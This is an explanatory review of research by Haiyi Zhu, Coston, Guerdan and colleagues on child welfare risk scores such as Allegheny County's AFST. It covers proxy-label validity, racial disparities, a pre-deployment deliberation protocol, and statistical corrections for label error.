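# Haiyi Zhu and collaborators on validity and early deliberation in public-sector AI

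## A child welfare risk score and the workers who used it, to 2022

Haiyi Zhu is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Her field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Zhu says she both designs AI applications and studies, as a social scientist, how people behave around AI. Part of her research concerns the predictive tools used by public agencies. These tools estimate from past records how likely a future event is, and agencies consult them when deciding which family to investigate or who gets a place to live. Zhu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists Kenneth Holstein and Anna Kawakami as co-authors on most of the papers from this work. Zhiwei Steven Wu worked on the early child welfare studies, and Amanda Coston and Hoda Heidari joined for later papers on how an agency should judge a tool before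 building it.

The early studies centered on the hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, the hotline's workers have seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). A team that included Emily Putnam-Hornstein and was led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool for the county. It was the first of its kind in child welfare, and other agencies have since looked to it as a model.

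### One report to the hotline

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report in which a friend said that a single mother was using drugs and neglecting her four children, aged five to seventeen. Some of the children had pressing dental problems. A month earlier, someone had reported the same family because one child was missing school.

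Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. The county can usually choose whether to investigate a report of neglect. A worker makes this screening decision, either sending the report for investigation (screening it in) or not (screening it out). Investigators visit the home and talk with teachers and relatives. In severe cases, a court then orders the child's removal.

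The caseworker writes up the call, looks the family up in the county's records and runs the AFST, which uses hundreds of data items about each person in the report. In the first version, these covered demographic details, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history, use of public mental health and addiction services, and receipt of public benefits. The second version, which the county introduced in late 2018, dropped public benefits and added birth records. The model receives only a broad category for the allegation itself, such as neglect or substance abuse by a caregiver.

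The model predicts whether safety problems will be so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The first version also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The designers removed that model in 2018. The caseworker sees only a score from 1 to 20. Scores up to 9 count as low, 10 to 14 as medium, and 15 and above as high.

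The mother of four got an 11, which the caseworker considered low. The caseworker still recommended an investigation because of the combination of the drug allegation, the young children, the truancy and the dental problems. With only one or two of those, the caseworker would have recommended against it. A supervisor makes the final decision after seeing the report, the recommendation and the score. At a score of 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees has to document the reasons. Between August 2016 and May 2018, this default applied to 29.3% of the children in reports where the county could choose whether to investigate, and supervisors overrode it for 21.0% of those children.

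The caseworker wanted to know whether these four children were in danger, which nobody can observe directly from a hotline desk. Measurement researchers call this a construct, something the decision-maker cares about but cannot see. A model must be trained on a recorded outcome, and the county has records of which children courts removed from their homes. Removal is therefore the proxy label, the outcome the model predicts in place of the construct.

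Danger to a child and removal from the home often go together, but not always. Caseworkers told Cheng and colleagues that courts sometimes place a teenager outside the home because they have fallen out with a parent and refuse to return, even without abuse, and that many families with real safety problems are never candidates for removal. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the current page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is the construct the score is meant to measure, but the model that the department described in 2024 predicts removal.

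### Danger now and removal later

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) did about 37.5 hours of fieldwork at the hotline office over two visits. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They also sat with workers as apprentices would and asked them to think aloud, observing 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and 14 decisions by supervisors. Cheng and colleagues drew their interviews from the same fieldwork, so the two papers are not independent evidence about the office.

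The central finding is that workers judged immediate danger, while the score predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Workers wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge, whether the caregiver was on drugs, and whether the child felt unsafe. The score's designers had intended the difference, hoping that a long view would complement the workers' short one. In 2018, a county deputy director had explained the workers' resistance as a matter of learning to trust the number, but Kawakami and colleagues found a more fundamental objection. Some workers rejected basing a screening decision on long-term risk at all. Others were open to it but did not know how to combine a forecast of removal with what they had just heard on the phone. One screener also pointed out that the prediction was circular, because only the agency can remove children, so its own involvement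 raises the chance of the outcome that the model predicts.

Workers coped by weighing the score against information that was not in the records. Many earlier reports push the score up, but a screener who has spoken to the callers may know that two divorced parents keep reporting each other. In one case the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners followed the score less often when a technical fault had made it wrong. They guessed that the screeners were checking it against other information, and Kawakami and colleagues later saw workers do this.

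The workers also tried to work out how the tool behaved. The county had deliberately told them little, for fear that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So they bet on what a score would be, reran a report with one relative left out, and asked the person at the next desk. Many of their guesses were right, but some were wrong. Workers believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score, although additional children lower it. One supervisor still blamed public benefits for high scores more than two years after the designers had removed them from the model. The workers' corrections therefore drew on real knowledge of families but only a partial understanding of the tool.

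Many workers used the score as a tiebreaker when they were unsure and ignored it in the middle range, where it didn't help them decide. An analytics team reviewed how often the office overrode the default, and some workers said they had followed a high score against their own judgment to avoid being accused of not using the tool. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers watched the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, so workers' accounts of their own independence are not fully reliable. Several workers had stopped sending comments on questionable scores because the replies tended to explain why the score was right.

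### The racial gap, with and without the workers

Child welfare workers make racially uneven decisions even without an algorithm, so their discretion could have narrowed or widened the racial gaps in the score. Cheng and colleagues took county records on children reported between January 2015 and July 2018 and removed the reports in which workers had no choice. That left 51,750 entries from the period after the launch, one for each child in each report.

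They then compared the workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating all children who scored 15 or more and no others. Under that policy, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been screened in for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who could see the score screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. A cut-off of 15 produces one of the widest gaps of any they tested, but the workers' gap was smaller than the policy's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

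Workers screened out some children whom the score would have sent for investigation, who made up 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children. They also screened in some children with lower scores, who made up 13.1% of Black children and, as the overall rates imply, about 19.5% of white children. Few workers described this as a racial correction, and a supervisor called the narrower racial gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Most workers said they were giving less weight to a family's long record with public services, which is more common among Black families in the county's data, though five caseworkers said they allowed for biased reporting.

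In the county's first reply, on April 19, 2022, ten days before the conference at which the paper was due to appear, employees told the researchers that the county used a different dataset and different exclusions. The county sent the new files on April 27, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran all their analyses within two days, reporting the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

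| | Score alone: Black / white children screened in | Gap | Workers with the score: Black / white | Gap | Accuracy on the proxy labels: score alone / workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 71.0% / 51.0% | 20 points | 61.8% / 52.8% | 9 points | 51.0% / 46.5% |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 67.9% / 50.0% | 17.9 points | 50.2% / 43.1% | 7.1 points | 48.4% / 50.4% |

The rerun still showed the difference in gaps. The accuracy comparison reversed, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about whether the score or the workers predict better. They had doubted this comparison from the start because it measures how well workers predict removals and repeat reports, which the workers were not trying to do. The new data also weaken one reason for the cut-off of 15. Cheng and colleagues had chosen it partly because it would have screened in about as many children as the workers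 did. In the rerun, it would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children, compared with about 47% for the workers.

The county says more broadly that the tool never decides alone, and its developers make the same point. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison with an unsupervised score "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the AFST for use without people. They compared workers' decisions before and after the score was introduced, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both effects came mainly from high-scoring reports, which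 were most likely to fall under the default to investigate.

This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked what would happen without the workers. It is harder to reconcile with the rerun, in which the workers' gap fell only from 7.8 points before the launch to 7.1 after it. Rittenhouse and colleagues have the better design for that question, with more years of data and a check that the two groups' screening rates followed similar trends before 2016. However, two of the three authors built the tool, and their conclusion that Black and white children were both better off assumes that the proxy label is valid, because they count errors by later removals.

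Studies of other tools had similar findings on race. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), randomized child protection workers' access to a risk score and found a smaller racial gap in investigations of low-risk children when workers had the score, though Black children made up only about 4% of those involved with the system there. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomized evaluation on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. These results give little support to the fear that showing workers a score makes racial gaps worse. They do not apply to an agency that decides by the score alone, which was the case Cheng and colleagues warned about.

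### What became of the tools, and what people asked for

Allegheny County still uses the AFST in late 2026. According to the county's page, staff weigh the score alongside their own experience when deciding whether to open an investigation, offer services or do something less intrusive. The think tank FREOPP reports that the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in March 2026 on the opportunities in predictive risk modeling for child welfare.

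Oregon's Department of Human Services, by contrast, told staff in May 2022 that hotline workers would stop using the state's own screening algorithm at the end of June, to reduce disparities in which families the department investigated. It replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a checklist-based method.

Meanwhile, Zhu and her colleagues had begun to ask whether people wanted prediction at all. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held design workshops with people affected by the child welfare system and people who worked in it. Participants worried that predictive models would repeat or worsen the system's existing problems. They suggested using data to support families and communities, and some of their proposals needed little or no technology.

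In 2023, Tzu-Sheng Kuo, Zhu, Holstein and colleagues studied similar questions in homeless services. They used comic strips to explain each stage of a tool already in use to rank people for scarce housing, and asked county workers, service providers and unhoused people what they would change. Participants with no background in AI made criticisms of the tool's objective, its data and the way staff used it that were specific enough for a designer to act on.

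*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (2025), published in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2026, suggests that agencies so often built tools without hearing this first because the workers had low standing. For the paper, Kawakami, Taylor, Sarah Fox, Zhu and Holstein reviewed writing on AI in American social work, home health care and school teaching, where most workers are women and pay and status are low for the training required. They argue that managers and developers in these fields trust AI too much and the workers' expertise too little, and that each error reinforces the other.

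The authors name six ways in which this happens. Developers misunderstand what the workers know, put managers' needs ahead of workers' needs, leave workers out of the design, and evaluate the tool on terms that favor it. Workers then cannot refuse to use the tool, and they take the blame when it fails. In the social work example, the AFST, others misread how screeners decide, so the evaluations scored screeners on outcomes they were not trying to predict. This made their judgment look worse than it may have been, which makes it easier to leave workers out of the next design. Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, a short post about the paper, writes that in many of these workplaces failed tools are a more immediate problem than lost jobs, the usual worry about AI and work.

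The account fits what the hotline workers described, which is unsurprising because the authors built it partly from that fieldwork. It is less clear how much of the trouble comes from low status in particular. The authors note that judges and radiologists, whose professions are not devalued, also ignore decision tools that do not match how they work. Comparing high-status and low-status occupations that use similar tools would help separate the effect of status from that of a poor match between tool and work, but the paper covers only low-status occupations.

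## Testing whether a predictive tool is valid before building it, 2022–2023

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could object to what the score predicted only after the tool was deployed. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami, Zhu, Holstein and Heidari (2022) proposed that agencies look for such problems before they build anything. The paper won a best paper award in 2023 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

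Developers already had many checklists and documentation templates for responsible AI, and in 2019 Canada had begun requiring government agencies that use algorithms to complete impact assessments. Most of these dealt with values such as fairness and transparency. Coston and colleagues objected that people who use a checklist of steps to finish before release are already assuming the tool will be released. They wanted people to first ask whether a predictive model suits the task.

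### Why validity comes before fairness

They set three minimum criteria for using a predictive tool in a high-stakes decision. Validity is how well a model captures what its designers intend it to capture. Value alignment is how well it complies with the shared values of the people it affects, such as fairness and privacy. Reliability is how consistent its results are across time, users and conditions. A reliable measure can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high. The criteria overlap, and the authors do not claim that the list is complete.

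Their main example comes from the criminal courts, where judges decide whom to release before trial. Judges care whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers usually train models on re-arrests. In the United States, arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that Black and white people commit at similar rates.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. Re-arrest rates are then 10% and 5%. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would flag twice as many people in the first group as in the second. An auditor who compared its predictions with the arrest records would find no errors in either group, although the model missed ten reoffenders in the first and fifteen in the second.

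An agency therefore cannot tell whether a model is fair until it knows what the model predicts, and Coston and colleagues warn that attempts to make an invalid model fair may backfire. Validity does not strictly come before fairness, however, because deciding what counts as neglect is partly a question of values.

### The kinds of validity

Social scientists have long divided validity into parts that they can check separately. The broadest is construct validity, which is how well the measured quantity represents the intended concept. Face, content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity are aspects of construct validity. Internal and external validity come from the theory of experiments.

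| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measure looks like a measure of the construct | The share of positive reviews looks like a measure of customer satisfaction |
| Content | The measure represents the construct well, usually in the judgment of experts | Pediatricians agree that a list of injuries covers what they mean by physical abuse |
| Convergent | The measure agrees with another measure of the same construct, taken at the same time | A short depression questionnaire matches psychiatrists' diagnoses |
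| Discriminant | The measure does not track a different concept | Tests of social intelligence often fail because their scores follow mental alertness |
| Predictive | The measure predicts a related outcome later on | An entrance exam predicts students' grades |
| Internal | A study's claims hold in the setting of the study | Workers in a laboratory decide faster because of a score, and not because of practice |
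| External | The claims also hold for other people, places and times | The same workers decide faster at a busy hotline |

Checking face validity can rule out a measure but does little to prove it valid. A convergent check can mislead when both measures share a flaw. For instance, re-arrests and convictions would agree fairly well because both depend on whom the police arrest.

### Inputs, outcomes and populations

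Coston and colleagues sort the threats to a model's validity into attribute, target and population misalignment.

Attribute misalignment concerns the model's inputs. Each input should have a plausible causal connection to the outcome, because a coincidence in old data is unlikely to recur in new data. Attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces lack even face validity, since research has discredited the idea that faces reveal character. The connection can be indirect. For example, race is an established risk factor for dying of COVID-19, plausibly because it affects access to healthcare. The AFST's first version used receipt of public benefits, which could be connected to neglect through poverty, but a plausible connection does not settle whether a county should count receiving benefits against a family.

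Target misalignment occurs when the recorded outcome differs from the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a model may use the cost of a patient's care to stand in for how sick the patient is. Measurement error, selective labels and the effect of the decision on the outcome all contribute to target misalignment. Coston, Holstein and others analyzed these problems in later papers.

Population misalignment arises when the people in the data differ from the people the agency will score. Lenders, for example, learn who defaults only among the applicants they approved. In earlier work, Coston and co-authors found that a lending model's disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Kallus and Zhou found a similar problem in records of New York's stop-and-frisk policing. A model could have equal error rates across groups among the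 people police had stopped but significantly unequal ones among all the city's residents.

A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool whose data covered 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong there and courts detain too many people.

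Analysts can partly correct for such a difference if they know the inputs for the new population, even without the outcomes. They give each old case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $x$ is the case's combination of inputs and $p$ is how common that combination is in each population. If teachers made 10% of the old reports to a hotline and make 30% of the new ones, each old report from a teacher gets a weight of 3 and every other report a weight of about 0.78. The model's weighted average error on the old reports then estimates its error on the new ones. The method assumes that cases with the same inputs carry the same risk in both populations.

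No dataset matches its target perfectly, if only because the data describe the past. Coston and colleagues therefore want agencies to judge how large the mismatch is.

### The protocol, with answers for a hotline

They then outlined a five-part deliberation protocol, a set of questions that a group answers before deciding whether to build or adopt a tool. The group could include developers, managers, procurement staff, frontline workers and community members. The paper's sample answers for a child welfare hotline are hypothetical, though the authors had worked with county and state agencies for several years.

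The group begins by describing the decision. In the example, a hotline worker reads the caller's allegations and the administrative records, and screens in the report if the child may be in immediate danger or at risk of later harm or neglect. Screening out is right if the child is not at risk. Someone has already chosen to report the family, and after an investigation someone will choose whether to offer services. This description includes both immediate danger and long-term risk, which workers in Allegheny County had trouble combining.

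To check construct validity, the group first writes down what it would ask an oracle that knows the future. In the example, the question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The group then compares this with the outcomes that the agency records. One candidate is another report to the hotline within, say, six months, which the agency can observe for every family, investigated or not. But people sometimes report families where nothing is wrong and miss children who are suffering, and at the same level of risk they are more likely to report poor families and families of color. The other candidate is removal from home within two years, which the agency observes only after an investigation.

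The AFST's discarded second model had predicted repeat reports. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that this model "lacked face validity" because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Asking the oracle question might have exposed the problem before launch.

Internal validity has a narrower meaning in the protocol than in the table above. The group has to name inputs that plausibly raise or lower the risk of the oracle's outcome, and give evidence for each. In the example, an earlier finding of neglect raises the risk, and regular care from a grandmother lowers it.

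To assess external validity, the group compares the training data with the cases the tool will later assess. The hypothetical agency has all reports to its state's hotline from 2015 to 2020 and expects to use the tool for at least five more years. In mid-2019, the state began requiring teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse. Calls increased, including some that would not have been made under the old rule. Reweighting the data by type of caller might not fix this, because a teacher who has to report may call on weaker suspicions than one who called by choice.

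In the last part, on tradeoffs, the group weighs the tool's potential benefits against the problems it has found. The sample agency hopes the tool will summarize records that screeners have no time to read in full and flag some children whom they would otherwise screen out. Coston and colleagues set no threshold at which the problems should stop a project, so two agencies could give the same answers and decide differently.

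The authors suggest that agencies publish their answers, so that outsiders can judge a tool on more than whether it looks sensible. An independent board could also review the answers, much as ethics boards review research on human subjects, though its members would have biases too.

### What hospital records show about the removal score

The best evidence for removal as a proxy label comes from outside the child welfare system, and Coston and colleagues use it as their example of predictive validity. This evidence is a 2020 study by Vaithianathan, who had led the development of the AFST, and colleagues. They compared the removal-risk scores of 47,305 children reported to the county between April 2010 and May 2016 with records of the children's visits to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh.

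| Reason for hospital visit | Highest-scoring 5%, per 100 children | Lowest-scoring half, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The score was not associated with visits for cancer, which the researchers included as a check. They concluded that removal was "a reasonable proxy for child harm".

This is good evidence of predictive validity because the outcomes came from a hospital rather than from the agency that removes children. The cancer check adds some evidence of discriminant validity, since a score that only picked out frequent hospital patients should have predicted cancer visits too. An agency could also run this kind of study before launching a tool, since the hospital visits dated from 2002 to 2015, before the county introduced the AFST.

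The comparison also does not separate danger at home from hardship, because poverty could raise both the score and the rate of injuries without affecting cancer. Content validity remains uncertain for neglect, because a hungry or unsupervised child may never need a hospital. The figures leave out the 45% of children between the two groups, in the middle of the scale, where workers found the score least helpful. In the top group, 98 of every 100 children had no recorded visit for an abuse injury, although hospital records miss much abuse.

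Some evidence from elsewhere supports external validity. Grimon and Mills found in their Colorado trial (*Better Together?*) that children with higher scores from a similar model had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment. The pattern was consistent across the main racial, ethnic, gender and income groups.

### Whether an imperfect label beats unaided judgment

A defender of the AFST could concede all these gaps and reply that hotline workers are imperfect too. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an ethics review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time. According to the review, not using the most accurate measure would also raise ethical problems.

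However, the developers had measured accuracy on the proxy labels. Wang and colleagues recount that the developers reported 77% for removal and 73% for repeat reports, and compared the tool to a mammogram. The developers later found these estimates too optimistic because of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it should not have.

Testing the defender's reply would require comparing what happens to children with and without the score, using an outcome that does not depend on the agency's decisions. The county's impact evaluations relied on agency records. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if further action followed, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By then, the designers had dropped repeat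 reports from the AFST. The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), judged longer-term success by later reports and removals.

The Colorado trial came much closer to the right test. Grimon and Mills randomized which households' removal scores were visible to teams of about five workers. The trial covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022 and used outcome data from hospitals across the state. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. It also lowered an index of six kinds of hospital visit by 0.05 standard deviations, an effect that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and equals about 11% of the difference between children who went into foster care and those who did not. The overall rate of investigations did not change.

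This supports giving workers a score more than it supports the proxy label. Workers investigated more of the children who were coming to harm, but not more of those with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score helped them focus on the current allegation and on changes in the family. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done.

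The result may not carry over to Allegheny County. The Colorado teams had no policy of investigating high-scoring cases by default, they made decisions as a group, and their county is 92% white. Vaithianathan's center built the tool and supplied the scores, although the researchers registered the experiment in advance and got their outcome data from the state's hospital association.

The Northampton County trial is harder to interpret. Baron and colleagues found that access to a score led to fewer later reports of maltreatment, but it also led to more foster care placements among the children at highest predicted risk, and people have less occasion to report a child who no longer lives at home.

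Both trials needed a finished tool, so an agency deciding whether to build one cannot yet have this evidence about its own tool. It can look at results from similar agencies and plan a trial for the launch.

### A presumption against such tools

Whereas Coston and colleagues leave open whether a given tool will pass, Wang and colleagues presume that it will not. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and checked eight consequential ones, including the AFST, for seven flaws.

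Two of these flaws are target and population misalignment under other names. The other five would remain even if a model predicted the right outcome for the right people:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A family could get a high score because of poverty or because of abuse, and material help might solve only the first problem.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
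- When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a score that means the same level of risk in both will generally produce unequal rates of false alarms.
- People rarely have a practical way to contest a decision.
- People change their behavior in response to the tool. Parents who feel watched, for instance, may stop seeking help.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight tools. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" and argued that developers and agencies should bear the burden of proof, and they wrote 27 questions for them. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

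The eight cases are weak evidence of how often such tools fail, because the authors chose especially consequential tools and drew the flaws from past controversies. Their case against the AFST relies partly on a 20-point racial gap that Cheng and colleagues calculated by assuming that the county followed the score alone, which it never did. The Colorado result also counts against a blanket presumption, but Wang and colleagues say their argument is weaker when a person uses the score as one factor among several, as the Colorado workers did.

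The two papers also differ on remedies. Coston and colleagues describe statistical corrections for several kinds of misalignment. Wang and colleagues doubt that technical changes can remove the flaws without giving up much of what makes prediction attractive. They suggest rules that anyone could understand and argue about, such as partial lotteries or simple public categories like the age groups and occupations that determined who got the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States.

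*Against Predictive Optimization* allows that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harms. This is close to the defense in Allegheny County's ethics review, but it would require the county to do more than compare the alternatives' accuracy. Coston and the paper's four authors later worked together on *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

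Coston and colleagues call their protocol a sketch that contains only the top-level questions, and say that stakeholders and practitioners should help write the rest. In their view, good answers to these questions are not enough to justify a tool, because value alignment and reliability also matter, and an agency should revisit its decision as conditions change. They acknowledge that none of them were members of affected communities. They had not yet tried the protocol with an agency, and planned to study how practitioners dealt with validity before developing it further. They later developed it in a guidebook.

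## When the recorded outcome is not the outcome that matters, 2023–2026

Coston and Holstein later worked with Steven Wu and Luke Guerdan, also of Carnegie Mellon, to study how the causes of target misalignment interact. Zhu was not an author of that work. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines target variable bias as any systematic difference between the outcome people care about and the label a model predicts.

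### A diagram of the decision

Their analysis starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has five nodes.

| Node | What it stands for | At a child welfare hotline |
|---|---|---|
| X | Information the model receives | County records about the family |
| Z | Information only the human has | What the caller says on the phone |
| D | The decision, which may combine human judgment with the model's prediction | Screening the report in or out |
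| Y* | The true outcome, which nobody records | Harm to the child |
| Y | The proxy label | Removal from home within two years |

X influences both the human's judgment and the model's prediction, while Z influences only the human's judgment. The link from Y* to Y represents measurement, which assumes that the label reflects the true outcome. The arrows between the information and the outcomes can point either way, because a disease can cause a test result and something in a patient's history can lead to a disease.

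The most important arrow runs from the decision to both outcomes. An investigation may protect a child, and it may also lead to a removal. Many laboratory tasks have no such arrow; guessing the number of jellybeans in a jar, for example, does not change the number.

### Five sources of bias

Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the true outcome and the label, as when re-arrest is used to measure reoffending or a manager's reviews are used to measure job performance. It can occur whether or not the decision changes the outcome, while the other four sources arise only when it does.

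Intervention effects are the changes that past decisions made to the outcomes in the data. Suppose 40 of every 100 children with a certain kind of record would be harmed if nobody stepped in, but the county has investigated nearly all such families and cut the number to 10. A model trained on these outcomes would put the next such child's risk at about 10%, but the AFST's developers wanted the score to measure a child's risk before the county intervened. In 2020, Coston and others showed that models trained this way underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

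Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases that received a certain decision. A child the county never investigates has no removal on record, whatever happens at home. Selection bias occurs when X or Z influenced past decisions, so the outcome data contain too many people from some groups and too few from others. It is one cause of population misalignment.

Confounding occurs when something missing from the records influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, if a caller describes an unconscious parent, the screener has a reason to investigate and the child is also in more danger. An analyst with only the records might see more harm among investigated children and blame the investigations. Standard methods of causal inference cannot fully correct for this. When the decision does not affect the outcome, unrecorded information is an advantage, because the human can supply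 what the model lacks.

These four problems overlap because they all come from observing only what followed the decision that was made, not what would have followed the alternative. Separating them is still useful because they need different remedies.

### What accuracy figures leave out

These problems may not show up in a model's reported accuracy. Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into a measurement step, in which developers choose a label, and a prediction step, in which they train a model to predict it. Developers can test the prediction step on cases held back from training, but they can't test the measurement step this way because no dataset contains the true outcome.

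The authors recommend the Oracle Test for finding problems with the label itself. Alexandra Chouldechova and others proposed the test in 2018 in a study of child maltreatment hotlines. In the test, a group imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain.

Most experiments on how people use predictions have not addressed this question. Guerdan and colleagues extended an earlier survey of such experiments through 2022 and kept 72 that matched their subject. In 66 of these (92%), the researchers assumed that the label was the true outcome, that the human and the model had the same information, and that the decision did not affect the outcome. Of the other six, two gave people information that the model lacked, one dealt with measurement error, one with selection bias, and two with goals other than predicting risk. None of the 72 varied the effect of decisions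 on outcomes or combined several sources of bias.

This doesn't make the 66 studies wrong, and the true count is a good label when people are estimating jellybeans. But it meant that no experiment had separated justified doubts about a label from mere dislike of algorithms. Hotline workers in Allegheny County and a deputy director had disagreed about which of the two explained the workers' resistance to the score.

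### The cost of care as a measure of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen label is an American health care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited in 2019. It helped decide which patients to consider for a program of extra care, using the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. But patients who get less care than they need also cost less. The researchers traced racial disparities in access to care to this choice of label.

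In a second paper, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), Guerdan, Coston and the same two colleagues re-analyzed the audit's public data, an artificial dataset that preserves the main statistical patterns of the real records. They measured need by the number of active chronic conditions, and split patients into high and low need, and high and low cost, at the 55th percentile, the cut-off the program used for its recommendations.

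| Patients | Number | Low-need patients with high costs (false positive rate) | High-need patients with low costs (false negative rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 37% | 39% |
| Enrolled | 452 | 64% | 13% |

A likely reason for the difference is that enrolled patients get closer medical attention, which raises their costs even when their health is the same. If so, the label's error rates depend on the decision that the model informs. The evidence is not conclusive, because enrollment was not random and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. The racial finding probably stands, since Obermeyer and colleagues had found that the program's effects did not differ by race.

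### Recovering the true rate

An invented example shows how a county could correct for a label that misses some cases and wrongly flags others. The county wants to predict harm to children and uses re-referral, another report to the hotline, as the label. In both group A and group B, 10% of children are harmed. In group A, 50% of the harmed children and 10% of the unharmed are re-referred. In group B, where people report more readily, the rates are 80% and 20%.

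Of 1,000 children in group A, 100 suffer harm, and 50 of them are re-referred, along with 90 of the 900 unharmed children. That makes 140, or 14%. In group B, the numbers are 80 and 180, which makes 260, or 26%. A perfect predictor of re-referral would therefore rate group B at almost twice the risk of group A, although the true rates are equal. In general,

$$p = a + (1 - a - b)\,p^*$$

where $p$ is the rate of the label, $p^*$ is the true rate, $a$ is the label's false positive rate and $b$ is its false negative rate. For group A, $a$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 0.50. For group B, both are 0.20. Solving for the true rate gives

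$$p^* = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

which is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.10 for group A and (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10 for group B.

The formula also applies to individual children if the error rates are the same throughout a group. A child in group A with a true risk of 30% would get a predicted risk of 22%, while a child in group B with a true risk of 10% would get 26%. A county that investigated children with the highest scores first would therefore investigate the lower-risk child before the higher-risk one.

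The county can make this correction only if it knows $a$ and $b$. To measure them directly, it would have to know which children came to harm, and it uses the label because nobody knows that. A bad guess can give a worse estimate than no correction. For example, if the county used group A's error rates for group B, it would estimate a true rate of 40%.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from outside knowledge, which they call anchors. If experts can identify children who are certainly safe, the re-referral rate among them is $a$. If they can identify children who are certain to suffer harm, the share of those children without a re-referral is $b$. Researchers who know only one rate can calculate the other from a survey estimate of how common harm is overall. In group A, 10% of safe children are re-referred, so $a$ is 10%. If a survey estimates that 10% of the group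 suffers harm, $b$ is 50%. Medical researchers already make such estimates, for example of how many heart attacks go undiagnosed.

### Correcting for label error and the decision together

A single pair of error rates is not enough when the decision changes the label. Guerdan and colleagues describe a patient who is left out of a care program and has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. In the program, the same patient would have avoided the heart attack, but a doctor would have diagnosed one by mistake. The first error is a false negative and the second is a false positive, so their method uses separate error rates for each decision.

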